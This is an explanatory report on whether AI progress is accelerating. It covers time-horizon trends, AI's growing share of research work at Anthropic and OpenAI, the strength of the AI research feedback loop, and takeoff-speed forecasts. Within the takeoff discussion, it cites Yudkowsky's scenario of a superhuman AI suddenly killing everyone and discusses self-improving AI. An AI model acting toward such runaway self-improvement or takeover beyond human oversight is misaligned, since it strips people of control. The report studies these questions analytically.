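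When Ho and colleagues allowed the growth rate to change once, the best fit was a rise from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year in April 2024. That was several months before the rise of reasoning models such as o1, which work through a problem at length before answering. Ho and colleagues think these models are the likely reason progress after September 2024 ran slightly ahead of the earlier trend. Every model that set a new record after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

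The pace does not seem to have kept rising afterwards. Capability rose by 0.37 units in the eight months between o1 and GPT-5, or about 0.55 a year, which is no faster than the average since the change. Two models are limited evidence, but the trend looks more like a single speed-up than the continuing acceleration that the argument for an intelligence explosion requires.

### The same progress on different scales

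The index rises in a straight line while time horizons rise exponentially, yet both describe much the same progress. Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of the time horizon rises in step with capability:

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58).

| Model | Capability, C | Horizon from the formula | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| o1 | 2.28 | 46 minutes | 40 minutes |
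| o3 | 2.51 | 1.8 hours | 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 3 hours | 3 hours |

The agreement is partly built in, because the formula was fitted to METR's data, but the formula still shows how to convert one scale to the other. Each gain of 0.55 units on the index multiplies the horizon by 7.6, so a steady gain of that size each year doubles the horizon about every four months. Similarly, each fixed gain in the chess ratings that Thorstad cited multiplies the odds of winning by a fixed factor. The claim that AI is improving exponentially is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the scale.

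Human time may also be a less regular scale of task difficulty than it appears. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's method assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data, and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

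Their revised estimates differ most for models of the GPT-4 generation, whose horizons lie between 2 and 15 minutes. They do not dispute the overall exponential rise, but they see no reason why the relationship between task length and difficulty should stay regular for tasks longer than METR's current ones. If week-long tasks turned out to be barely harder for AI than two-day tasks, a small improvement in the models would greatly lengthen the horizon, and a chart in hours would show an acceleration.

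Changing the scale can make super-exponential growth look exponential, or exponential growth look linear. Ord points out that a finite-time singularity is harder to remove, because if a quantity becomes infinite at some date, so does its logarithm. The singularity disappears only on a scale that gives perfection a finite value. Ord warns that the time horizon could have a harmless singularity of this kind.

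For example, suppose an AI system makes fatal mistakes at random, and the rate falls steadily from 0.4 per hour of human work to 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 over three years. Its 50 per cent horizon rises from 1.7 hours to 2.3, 3.5 and 6.9. A year later the system makes no mistakes, so it can complete a task of any length and its horizon is infinite. The horizon has grown hyperbolically, while the error rate has only fallen linearly to zero. The system would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from few examples. Ord also notes that a longer horizon does not by itself shorten each round of AI development.

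### What drives the trend

Computing power has grown about as regularly as time horizons. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that the compute OpenAI used for experiments and training rose from 2018 to 2025 at nearly the same rate as its models' time horizons. Both doubled roughly every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year.

They then built a model in which the growth of compute causes the growth of horizons. The horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency follows Jones's equation, but experimental compute takes the place of researchers. Once growth has settled down,

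growth rate of the horizon = γ(1 + r) × growth rate of compute,

where r is the return to research and γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1 per cent. If r is 1, half the growth comes directly from larger training runs. The other half comes from better algorithms, which researchers find because they can afford more experiments every year.

AI does none of the research in this model, yet horizons grow exponentially for as long as compute does. The exponential growth observed so far is therefore no evidence that AI has been improving itself, since growth in compute alone would produce it. The two explanations make different predictions for when compute grows more slowly. In the model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon, so a doubling time of seven months becomes 14 months.

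Using their index, Ho and colleagues also estimate that better algorithms would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year if training compute were held constant, compared with the 0.55 units gained each year in total. The plausible range for the algorithms' contribution is 0.1 to 0.5 units. But this contribution may still depend on budgets, because finding the algorithms took growing research staffs and more experiments.

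Whitfill and colleagues checked their model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models were trained with much the same methods but different amounts of compute. Horizons rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, over a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute. The rise levelled off somewhat among the largest models, but less so after a correction for how well each model's size suited its training data. The researchers consider the result consistent with their theory but not decisive.

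One forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its spending, under which compute stays close to its past trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. Models would then complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the simple trend implies. They would reach an 80 per cent success rate on those tasks seven years later than the simple trend implies.

These delays depend on the model's strong assumption that experimental compute is the only input to research, so adding any number of AI researchers would leave progress unchanged. Whitfill and colleagues state that this assumption excludes a self-sustaining acceleration in software. Their forecast assumes a weak feedback loop, so it can't be used as evidence that the loop will stay weak.

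The faster growth since 2024 also does not follow from their model, because they treat the growth of both compute and horizons as constant. Something else must have changed, though not necessarily AI taking over research. *METR time horizons now 10x year* links the pace to reinforcement learning. Companies can increase spending on reinforcement learning very quickly while it is a small part of the budget. The post predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once it is a large part. If reinforcement learning began with 1 per cent of training compute and grew tenfold a year while the total tripled, it would take up the whole budget in less than four years. After that, it could grow only as fast as the total.

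A new method can therefore produce several years of faster progress without any feedback. Reasoning models may not explain all of the change in the index, because its best-fitting date, April 2024, is a few months before they appeared. Feedback is a less likely cause of that change, because AI systems did much less of the research in 2024 than they do now. Feedback is harder to rule out as a cause of any acceleration in 2026.

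### Whether the data can tell the curves apart

In its first study, METR found that an exponential fitted the horizons of models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR does not fit an S-curve, because growth has shown no sign of slowing and any estimate of the ceiling would be unreliable.

That comparison is weak evidence about the years since. Horizons have grown faster since 2024, but this fits a single switch to a steeper exponential as well as it fits the continuing acceleration of a hyperbola. To tell the two apart, researchers need to know whether the doubling time has kept shrinking since 2024. The newest models would provide the clearest evidence, but METR can hardly measure their horizons. Jonas Moss, whose February 2026 statistical critique Nguyen and Fithian cite, holds that METR's data cannot be used to distinguish between trajectories.

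The index draws on a wider range of tests, but detecting acceleration with it is also difficult. When Ho and colleagues simulated AI progress that suddenly doubled in speed, their method usually detected the change within two or three months. But when they simulated steady progress, it falsely reported an acceleration 38 per cent of the time on average, and between 14 and 54 per cent depending on how noisy the data were. In the real data, the April 2024 increase was 1.95-fold, just below the twofold threshold they had chosen for reporting an acceleration.

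METR's time horizons began growing faster at about the same time and by a similar factor, 1.75, which makes the change more credible. But both measures mostly reflect the same few leading models, so neither independently confirms the other. AI progress probably became faster around 2024. The data do not establish that its growth rate has continued to rise, and they show no sign of an approaching ceiling.

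### Tasks that are hard to check

Progress could also be exponential on METR's tasks but much slower on other work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's chart with figures from inside OpenAI. He reports that the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems complete 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. He thinks automatically scored tests favour clear-cut tasks and leave out most of the messiness of real work.

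Four months at one company is a short record. Staff may also give better models harder tasks, which would hide some of the improvement. But Naam's figures concern the work that matters for the feedback loop, whereas most of METR's original tasks were exercises designed to be easy to score.

METR published new results on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues say these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR's update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities still improved exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. They did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

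In another task, models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. Newsroom America suggests that the gap exists because reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm. Designing good tests and choosing what to work on next are both part of AI research, so failure at such tasks limits the feedback loop more directly than a low score on a coding exercise would.

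## How much AI now speeds up AI research

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. Even if AI does most of the work, researchers may not be several times faster, and even if they are, AI may not be improving several times faster. People often make both inferences.

Suppose researchers spend 40 per cent of their time writing code, and AI does nine-tenths of that work without taking any of their time. Work that took them 100 hours now takes 64, so they are about 1.6 times as fast. If labour counts for a third of research effort and computing for the rest, as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation, total research effort rises by only 16 per cent. If better algorithms produce half of AI progress and larger training runs the other half, AI improves at most 8 per cent faster, even though it does 90 per cent of the coding.

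### How much of the work AI does

In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. Seven months later, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed that this had come true even at Anthropic. In January 2026 an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that AI was writing between 70 and 90 per cent of the company's code. A study in *Science* that month estimated that AI had written about 29 per cent of the Python functions that American programmers posted on GitHub, so Anthropic was far from typical.

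Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI wrote more than 80 per cent of the lines of code that engineers merged into the company's main codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The company's leaders have quoted 90 per cent or more, but they include scripts and experimental code.

The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because the figure measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Some of the extra code is also work that nobody would have done before. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes to reduce one kind of error. The supervising engineer thought this would have taken a person four years. Anthropic is unlikely to have paid someone to do that, so the fixes were probably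 worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time.

In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, which covers research as well as code. It uses a scale by Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, which Anthropic describes as AI "leading" the work. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

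People still supervise the work that Claude "leads". A small improvement in Claude could have caused the rise from 1 to 26 per cent, if many tasks were just below the AL4 boundary. Even if the work that Claude leads took people no time and everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast.

Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method for such measurements and that AI systems may be poor judges of work that AI has done.

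OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announces that the company has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research staff were running AI agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents had run for less total time than the staff worked. But an hour of agent time is not equivalent to an hour of a researcher's time, because an agent can spend it on something a person would have finished in a minute or never started. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of the agents' output.

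The agents also needed a lot of help. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. In a guest essay on the blog Noahpinion, Ramez Naam points out that the agents completed only 86 per cent of the shortest tasks, those under 15 minutes, without human intervention. He estimates that they completed tasks of roughly 15 minutes alone 80 per cent of the time, and finds that July was no better than the average for the year so far. On METR's own coding tasks, the comparable task length for Claude Mythos Preview is three hours.

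These results are compatible with OpenAI's claim, because an intern who needs correcting several times a day can still be useful. The 15-minute figure may also understate the agent's ability, since researchers sometimes intervene because they have changed their minds, not because the agent is failing. But for a feedback loop that runs without people, the figure is more relevant than the claim about tasks lasting days.

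### How much faster researchers become

A randomised trial is the best way to measure a speed-up. Researchers decide at random when people may use AI, so people cannot use it only for the tasks that suit it. METR ran such a trial with experienced open-source developers in early 2025 and found that AI made them less productive, as Cunningham and colleagues note. AI tools were much weaker then than in 2026, so the trial is weak evidence about the current speed-up. It is more useful as a reminder that AI can produce code quickly without saving its users time.

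In a METR survey published in May 2026, technical workers estimated that AI had made them between 1.4 and 2 times as productive. Anthropic got a higher figure when it polled 130 members of its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could have without any AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude extra work like the 800 fixes.

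Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower than fourfold, partly because METR had found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. METR raised the same objection to similar surveys in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses an earlier Anthropic report. But METR also warned against taking too much comfort from AI's limits, since research could accelerate substantially before AI automates all of it.

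Tests of particular skills show why a single figure for the speed-up can mislead. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that the gain depends on how inefficient the original code was, so real training runs would speed up far less. The comparison with people is still fair, because the models and people worked on the same code.

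Claude is much weaker at deciding what to do next. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions when the researcher had chosen an unproductive direction, and asked various Claude models for a next step. Another Claude, given the outcome of each session, compared each answer with the researcher's choice. It rated the model's answer better in 51 per cent of cases for the best model of November 2025, and in 64 per cent for Mythos Preview. But in a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' answers better only about 20 per cent of the time. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is evidence that the models are improving, but they do not yet choose better than researchers in general.

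Anthropic also let a group of agents run a whole project on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results, in 800 hours of combined running time and for about $18,000. Two researchers had closed 23 per cent in about a week. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic sells. AI should do best at this sort of work, because the agents could check every idea against a score.

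### Whether AI progress has sped up again

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the speed had doubled (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026). Estimates rose over the following months. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, cites a speed-up of at least 1.5-fold from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks.

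METR then investigated from inside Anthropic, with access to unreleased models' test scores, figures on computing and interviews with researchers. On 5 November 2026, it published an estimate that capabilities at the company were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the speedup.

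This is the best evidence so far that progress has accelerated again since the speed-up of 2024. Released models alone would not have been enough to show this because, as thezvi concedes, someone could argue that they show a single jump with Mythos and no lasting change in pace. With internal models included, the estimated acceleration was about 1.9-fold.

METR's figure compares the present with an earlier period, whereas Anthropic's statement in August compared research with and without AI, so the two figures can differ even if both are right. If Anthropic's progress is now twice as fast as before and AI accounts for just over half of the increase, then without AI it would still be almost 1.5 times as fast, perhaps because the company has more staff and chips. AI would therefore be speeding up progress by only about a third.

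Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up. He agreed that AI was accelerating the company's research but found it "hard to say exactly how much". METR acknowledges in its summary, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

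METR found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. But a company can double its pace of progress without having a feedback loop that would keep accelerating it.

### A test for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure whether the loop has reached that point. They multiply three numbers, which together describe one trip around it:

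loop strength = return to research × gain in research effort per index point × index points gained from better software.

Acceleration is self-sustaining if the product is above 1. The return to research, r, is assumed to be 1. The effect of better software on capability is estimated from how scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise with training compute, assuming that a gain in software efficiency helps as much as an equal gain in compute. This gives a value of about 6.5, which means each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index.

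The remaining number is how much each additional point raises research effort. It has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent, for progress to continue at the same pace without more people or chips. At that value, the 4.5 points from a doubling of efficiency also double research effort, which, with r at 1, just offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

To see how close AI is to this threshold, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. The researchers take Anthropic's self-reported fourfold gain at face value, although they consider it very likely too high. If research productivity rises fourfold over 16 points, it rises by about 9 per cent per point, well short of the 15 per cent threshold.

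If the true gain was twofold, the top of the range in METR's survey, the rise is only 4.4 per cent per point. The table also includes cases where labour is a third of research effort, because researchers who work twice as fast do not get twice as many chips.

| Speed-up of researchers over 16 points | Labour's share of research effort | Gain in effort per point | Loop strength | How many times stronger it must be |
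|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | all | 9% | 0.56 | 1.8 |
| 2-fold | all | 4.4% | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| 1.4-fold | all | 2.1% | 0.14 | 7.3 |
| 4-fold | one third | 2.9% | 0.19 | 5.3 |
| 2-fold | one third | 1.5% | 0.09 | 11 |

Every row falls short of the threshold. For the first row to reach it, researchers would have to be nearly 12 times as productive as in February 2025.

The result is still fragile, mainly because it depends on r. If r were 2.1, the highest of the recent values for language models, a fourfold speed-up counted as total effort would give a loop strength of 1.2, which is above the threshold. A twofold speed-up would give 0.6. The fourfold figure is also an imperfect match, because the staff who reported it were using Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8.

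An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. Suppose productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four. The average gain would still be 9 per cent per point, but the gain over the last four would be 19 per cent per point, enough to sustain acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues therefore claim only that the loop was too weak over the whole period, and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

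A loop below the threshold can still make progress much faster. If staff and computing for research keep growing at a steady rate, and we ignore the growth of training compute, a loop of strength s eventually multiplies the growth rate of software efficiency by 1/(1 − s). At a strength of 0.5, software eventually improves twice as fast as it would without the loop, and stays at that pace. METR's finding of a twofold acceleration is consistent with a loop at half the threshold strength, but also with one already past the threshold. A company could distinguish the two cases if it stopped adding people and chips, because its progress would slow down again if the loop were below the threshold.

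### Why Naam finds a larger shortfall

Naam estimates that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He accepts that AI makes researchers more productive and that powerful models can train and improve smaller ones. He expects AI to improve itself autonomously at some point, but thinks diminishing returns would prevent runaway improvement unless there is a major conceptual breakthrough.

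Most of the apparent disagreement between his estimate and that of Cunningham and colleagues could come from how much of the reported speed-up each side counts. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop needs to strengthen by a factor of less than two, but they deliberately make a generous assumption about how much AI helps. Counting labour as a third of research effort raises that factor to about 5 if researchers are four times as productive, and to about 11 if they are twice as productive.

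Cunningham and colleagues describe another method that also gives a result close to Naam's range. It starts from what companies spend on running AI systems as researchers. Older estimates imply that a one-point rise in the index is as useful as running 15 to 30 per cent more copies of the AI. How much this helps research as a whole depends on the size of AI labour's role, which the method measures by its share of research spending. If running AI systems took a tenth of that spending, one more point would add only 1.5 to 3 per cent to research effort, and the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger.

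The figure of a tenth is an illustration, because the companies do not publish the share. The estimates of how many copies a point is worth combine two studies of different tasks and older models, so the match with Naam's range could be a coincidence. Even so, the calculation explains how researchers can truthfully report large gains while the loop remains weak. They report how much more they get done on their own projects, but the strength of the loop depends on how much a slightly better AI adds to all research, including experiments delayed by a shortage of chips.

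### Signs that the loop is getting stronger

By the same method, the loop strengthens as companies spend more of their research budgets on running AI. OpenAI reports that the share of its research computing that goes to internal coding systems rose 100-fold in six months, which is therefore one of the strongest signs of change. The share cannot keep rising at that rate for long. If it is now 10 per cent, up from 0.1 per cent, it can rise at most tenfold more. With r at 1, the loop would reach the threshold only if AI labour accounted for somewhere between half and all of research spending.

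Cunningham and colleagues also argue that each step in capability now helps research more than earlier steps did. Moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2, neither of which was much use to researchers. They also cite Claude's improvement at choosing next steps and a test in which Mythos Preview beat human researchers who had 40 hours for the same task. But they report that leading models still fail most complex debugging problems.

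Anthropic argues, more boldly, that progress would keep compounding even if Claude never learned to choose good research directions, because people could spend nearly all their time choosing them while Claude did the rest. This would raise the pace of research, but the pace would stop rising once people's choices became the bottleneck. Anthropic already faces a smaller version of this problem, because Claude now writes code faster than people can review it.

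Cunningham and colleagues suggest a randomised trial of what extra capability adds, which could measure the gain from one model to the next much more directly than asking staff to imagine working without AI. A company could give the newer model to some teams and the older one to others, then compare how much each group discovers with the same number of chips. Opus 4.8 scores one index point more than Opus 4.7, so under their assumptions the loop would be self-sustaining if switching to the newer model made Anthropic's research as a whole 15 per cent more productive.

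## Forecasts of how fast a takeoff would be

The takeoff is the period in which AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Even with a self-sustaining feedback loop, this could take anywhere from weeks to decades. Forecasters disagree about how long it would last and measure it in different ways, so two people who both predict a "slow" takeoff may expect very different things.

### What "fast" and "slow" mean

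According to AI Impacts, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* defines a slow takeoff as one lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one as lasting months or years, and a fast one as lasting minutes to days.

Bostrom's equation sets the rate at which intelligence grows equal to design effort divided by the difficulty of improvement. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group post on his book, explains his terms for these two quantities, "optimisation power" and "recalcitrance". If effort doubles while recalcitrance triples, the rate of improvement falls by a third. The economists' return to research, r, expresses the same balance in a form that people can try to estimate. Bostrom's two quantities have no units, so his equation helps to organise the question but cannot produce a date. AI Impacts adds that the criteria for saying a takeoff has happened are usually vague.

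In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson argued about whether a takeoff would happen within one project or across the whole economy. Yudkowsky thought one project could find the key insights, let its AI improve itself, and soon outstrip the rest of the world combined. Hanson replied that intelligence depends on more tools and knowledge than any one team could invent. He expected teams to copy and buy from one another, which would keep leads small and spread faster growth through the economy. He also expected the first human-level machines to be copies of human brains. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out that this now looks less likely, but Hanson's argument about trade between teams does not depend on it.

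So far, companies' leads have been small. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts the gap between the top American companies at no more than two months. This favours Hanson's view, but Yudkowsky's claim is about what happens once AI does the research. If one company's progress then became ten times as fast, a two-month lead would equal 20 months of progress at the old pace.

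Paul Christiano later took over the gradualist side of the debate and proposed a test based on world output. A takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years means growing about 19 per cent a year, roughly six times the present rate, so even a "slow" takeoff would be the fastest economic change in history.

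Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argues that a slow takeoff is more likely because a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the full version. He concludes that somebody will build a slightly worse AI first, and that it will already transform the economy. Yudkowsky expects no economic transformation to give warning of superhuman AI. In his main scenario, economic growth stays at around 5 per cent a year until such an AI suddenly kills everyone.

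*A slow takeoff might still look fast* argues that Christiano's test can classify a takeoff as fast even when AI grows at a constant exponential rate. Suppose AI output starts at a thousandth of world output and quadruples every year, while all other output grows by 3 per cent a year. Total output rises by 3 per cent in the first year, 4 in the second, 7 in the third, 19 in the fourth and 58 in the fifth. When the first one-year doubling begins, halfway through the fifth year, total output is only two-thirds higher than it was four years earlier, so the takeoff counts as fast. If AI output only tripled each year, the takeoff would narrowly count as slow.

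The test is useful for asking how much economic warning people would get. It does not reveal whether AI research is accelerating.

### Davidson's models and their inputs

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, defines takeoff as the period from when AI could do 20 per cent of the cognitive work in the economy to when it could do all of it. During this period, AI does a growing share of the work of creating its successors, as Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* explains.

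The model needs two main guesses to turn this into years. One is how much effective compute, meaning computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, it would take to train an AI that can do all cognitive work. The other is how much less it would take to train one that can do 20 per cent of that work. For example, if the gap between them is 10,000-fold and effective compute grows tenfold a year, the takeoff lasts four years. If automation raises that growth to 30-fold a year, it lasts 2.7 years. Davidson's central estimate was about three years, but neither guess comes from a measurement, because no one has trained an AI that can do all cognitive work.

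Davidson and Houlden start later, when AI has already automated AI research. They imagine that a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast. This multiplies the labour by 900, but the stock of chips stays the same. They then ask how much faster software would improve:

| Method | Speed-up of software progress |
|---|---|
| Five researchers' direct estimates | 10-fold |
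| The same survey, adding up separate sources of gain | 28-fold |
| Researchers' estimates of how much a shortage of chips would slow them | 21-fold |
| A simple economic model | 15-fold |
| Value chosen for the simulation | 8-fold, with a range of 2 to 32 |

The economic model assumes that 30 times as many researchers make progress only 2.8 times as fast, because they duplicate work and share chips. Thinking 30 times as fast speeds up progress by a further factor of 5.5. Davidson and Houlden chose a value lower than any of the four methods suggests, partly because earlier AI systems would already have made the easiest improvements.

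Their estimate of the return to research also depends on judgement. They start with the estimate of 1.4 from computer vision, as Eth and Davidson did, and the same kinds of corrections raise it to 4 and then lower it to 3. They then lower it to 1.7 because researchers would no longer have ever larger systems to explore, and to 1.2 because returns should worsen over time. The simulation allows values from 0.4 to 3.6.

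Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with values drawn from these ranges. One year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, from software and computing power together:

| Progress | Chance of fitting into one year | Chance of fitting into four months |
|---|---|---|
| at least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| at least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

The one-year results depend little on the feedback loop. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has supplied half of recent progress, so software alone must improve six times as fast as before to deliver three years of progress in one. They treat every doubling of the initial speed-up between 2 and 32 as equally likely, which gives a 60 per cent chance that it exceeds 6. Ten years of progress in one would take a 20-fold speed-up, and the chance of an initial speed-up at least that large is 17 per cent. A single jump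 in speed with no further acceleration would therefore give almost the same headline figures.

The four-month results depend on acceleration. Without it, the chance of fitting three years of progress into four months would be about 21 per cent instead of 40, and ten years would not fit at all. So the simulation's best-known forecast is mainly of rapid growth, based on a guess about the initial speed-up. Its more extreme forecasts also depend on a favourable value of r.

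Davidson and Houlden have little confidence in the specific numbers. The scenario leaves out pauses to understand new systems or check that they are safe, which would slow the takeoff, and growth in computing power, which would speed it up. They mention that the researchers Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt a software explosion would bring more than a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency.

The later model of connected loops by Davidson and colleagues gives a more dramatic result. In one simple simulation, where AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, growth reaches a finite-time singularity within six years. This timing reflects the strength of the loops under those assumptions, and would change if the assumed shares of automation changed.

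### AI 2027 and how it has fared

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, follows a fictional company month by month. The company fully automates coding at the start of 2027 and has superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, by the end of the year. In a 2026 interview, AXRP's *50*, co-author Eli Lifland says that this timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when the group began writing. The group wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed, but did not necessarily think every event in it was likely.

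The AI 2027 group's method relies less on the return to research than Davidson and Houlden's does. The group estimates how long human researchers would need to get from one milestone to the next without AI, then divides by how much AI speeds them up. For instance, if people would need ten years and AI made them 20 times as fast, the step would take six months. Both inputs are judgements. Davidson and Houlden's model gives roughly a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion faster than the AI 2027 group's median forecast.

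In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025. It found that most of the qualitative predictions were on pace and that the quantitative measures had moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted speed. The group preferred to average by category because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Counting each prediction equally instead gives a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent.

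| Measure | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead over rival companies | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The SWE-bench score started at 72 per cent and rose only about a fifth as much as predicted. For METR's time horizons, the result depends on which prediction is used. Progress matched a central path from the group's original model, but was only two-thirds as fast as in a graph that the group had published with an error in it. AI was also speeding up research less than the scenario had assumed, mainly because the group had overestimated the speed-up at the start of 2025.

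At 65 per cent of the predicted pace, the one-year takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the group moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. This calculation applies the pace of the first nine months to the whole scenario, although people were still doing nearly all the research during that period. Results from those months can test the scenario's starting point and early trend, but not the acceleration it is best known for.

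The group has moved its dates both later and earlier. By the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation had slipped to late 2029. Coding counts as fully automated when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forward to mid-2028 and made Lifland's forecast, previously in the early 2030s, earlier by a similar amount. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) made the dates slightly earlier again. When the group graded its predictions, Kokotajlo expected about one year between full coding automation and superintelligence, and Lifland expected about two.

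More cautious forecasters have also been wrong, sometimes by expecting too little. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey that AI Digest ran about progress in 2025. Respondents predicted a score of 88 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, but the actual score was 81 per cent. AI Futures Project reports that the respondents underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two.

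Forecasters were further off in a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. Superforecasters, people with outstanding prediction records, gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts in the field gave it 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. So forecasters with good general records can still underestimate AI, though AI has improved fastest at tasks that are easy to check, such as mathematics contests.

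### What experts expect

Few surveys cover acceleration directly. In a small pilot study in 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters how likely it was that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029. The median expert put the probability at about 20 per cent and the median superforecaster at about 8 per cent. Both groups thought it unlikely, but the experts still gave it a substantial chance. The study came before the faster progress that METR found inside Anthropic in 2026.

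In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of more than 300 experts to divide their probability among scenarios for AI in 2030. On average, they gave 23 per cent to the fastest scenario, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. They gave 28 per cent to the slowest, in which AI is a useful assistant but falls short of transforming society. These forecasts concern how capable AI will be by a certain year. It could become that capable through steady exponential growth, so the forecasts cannot be combined with METR's figures.

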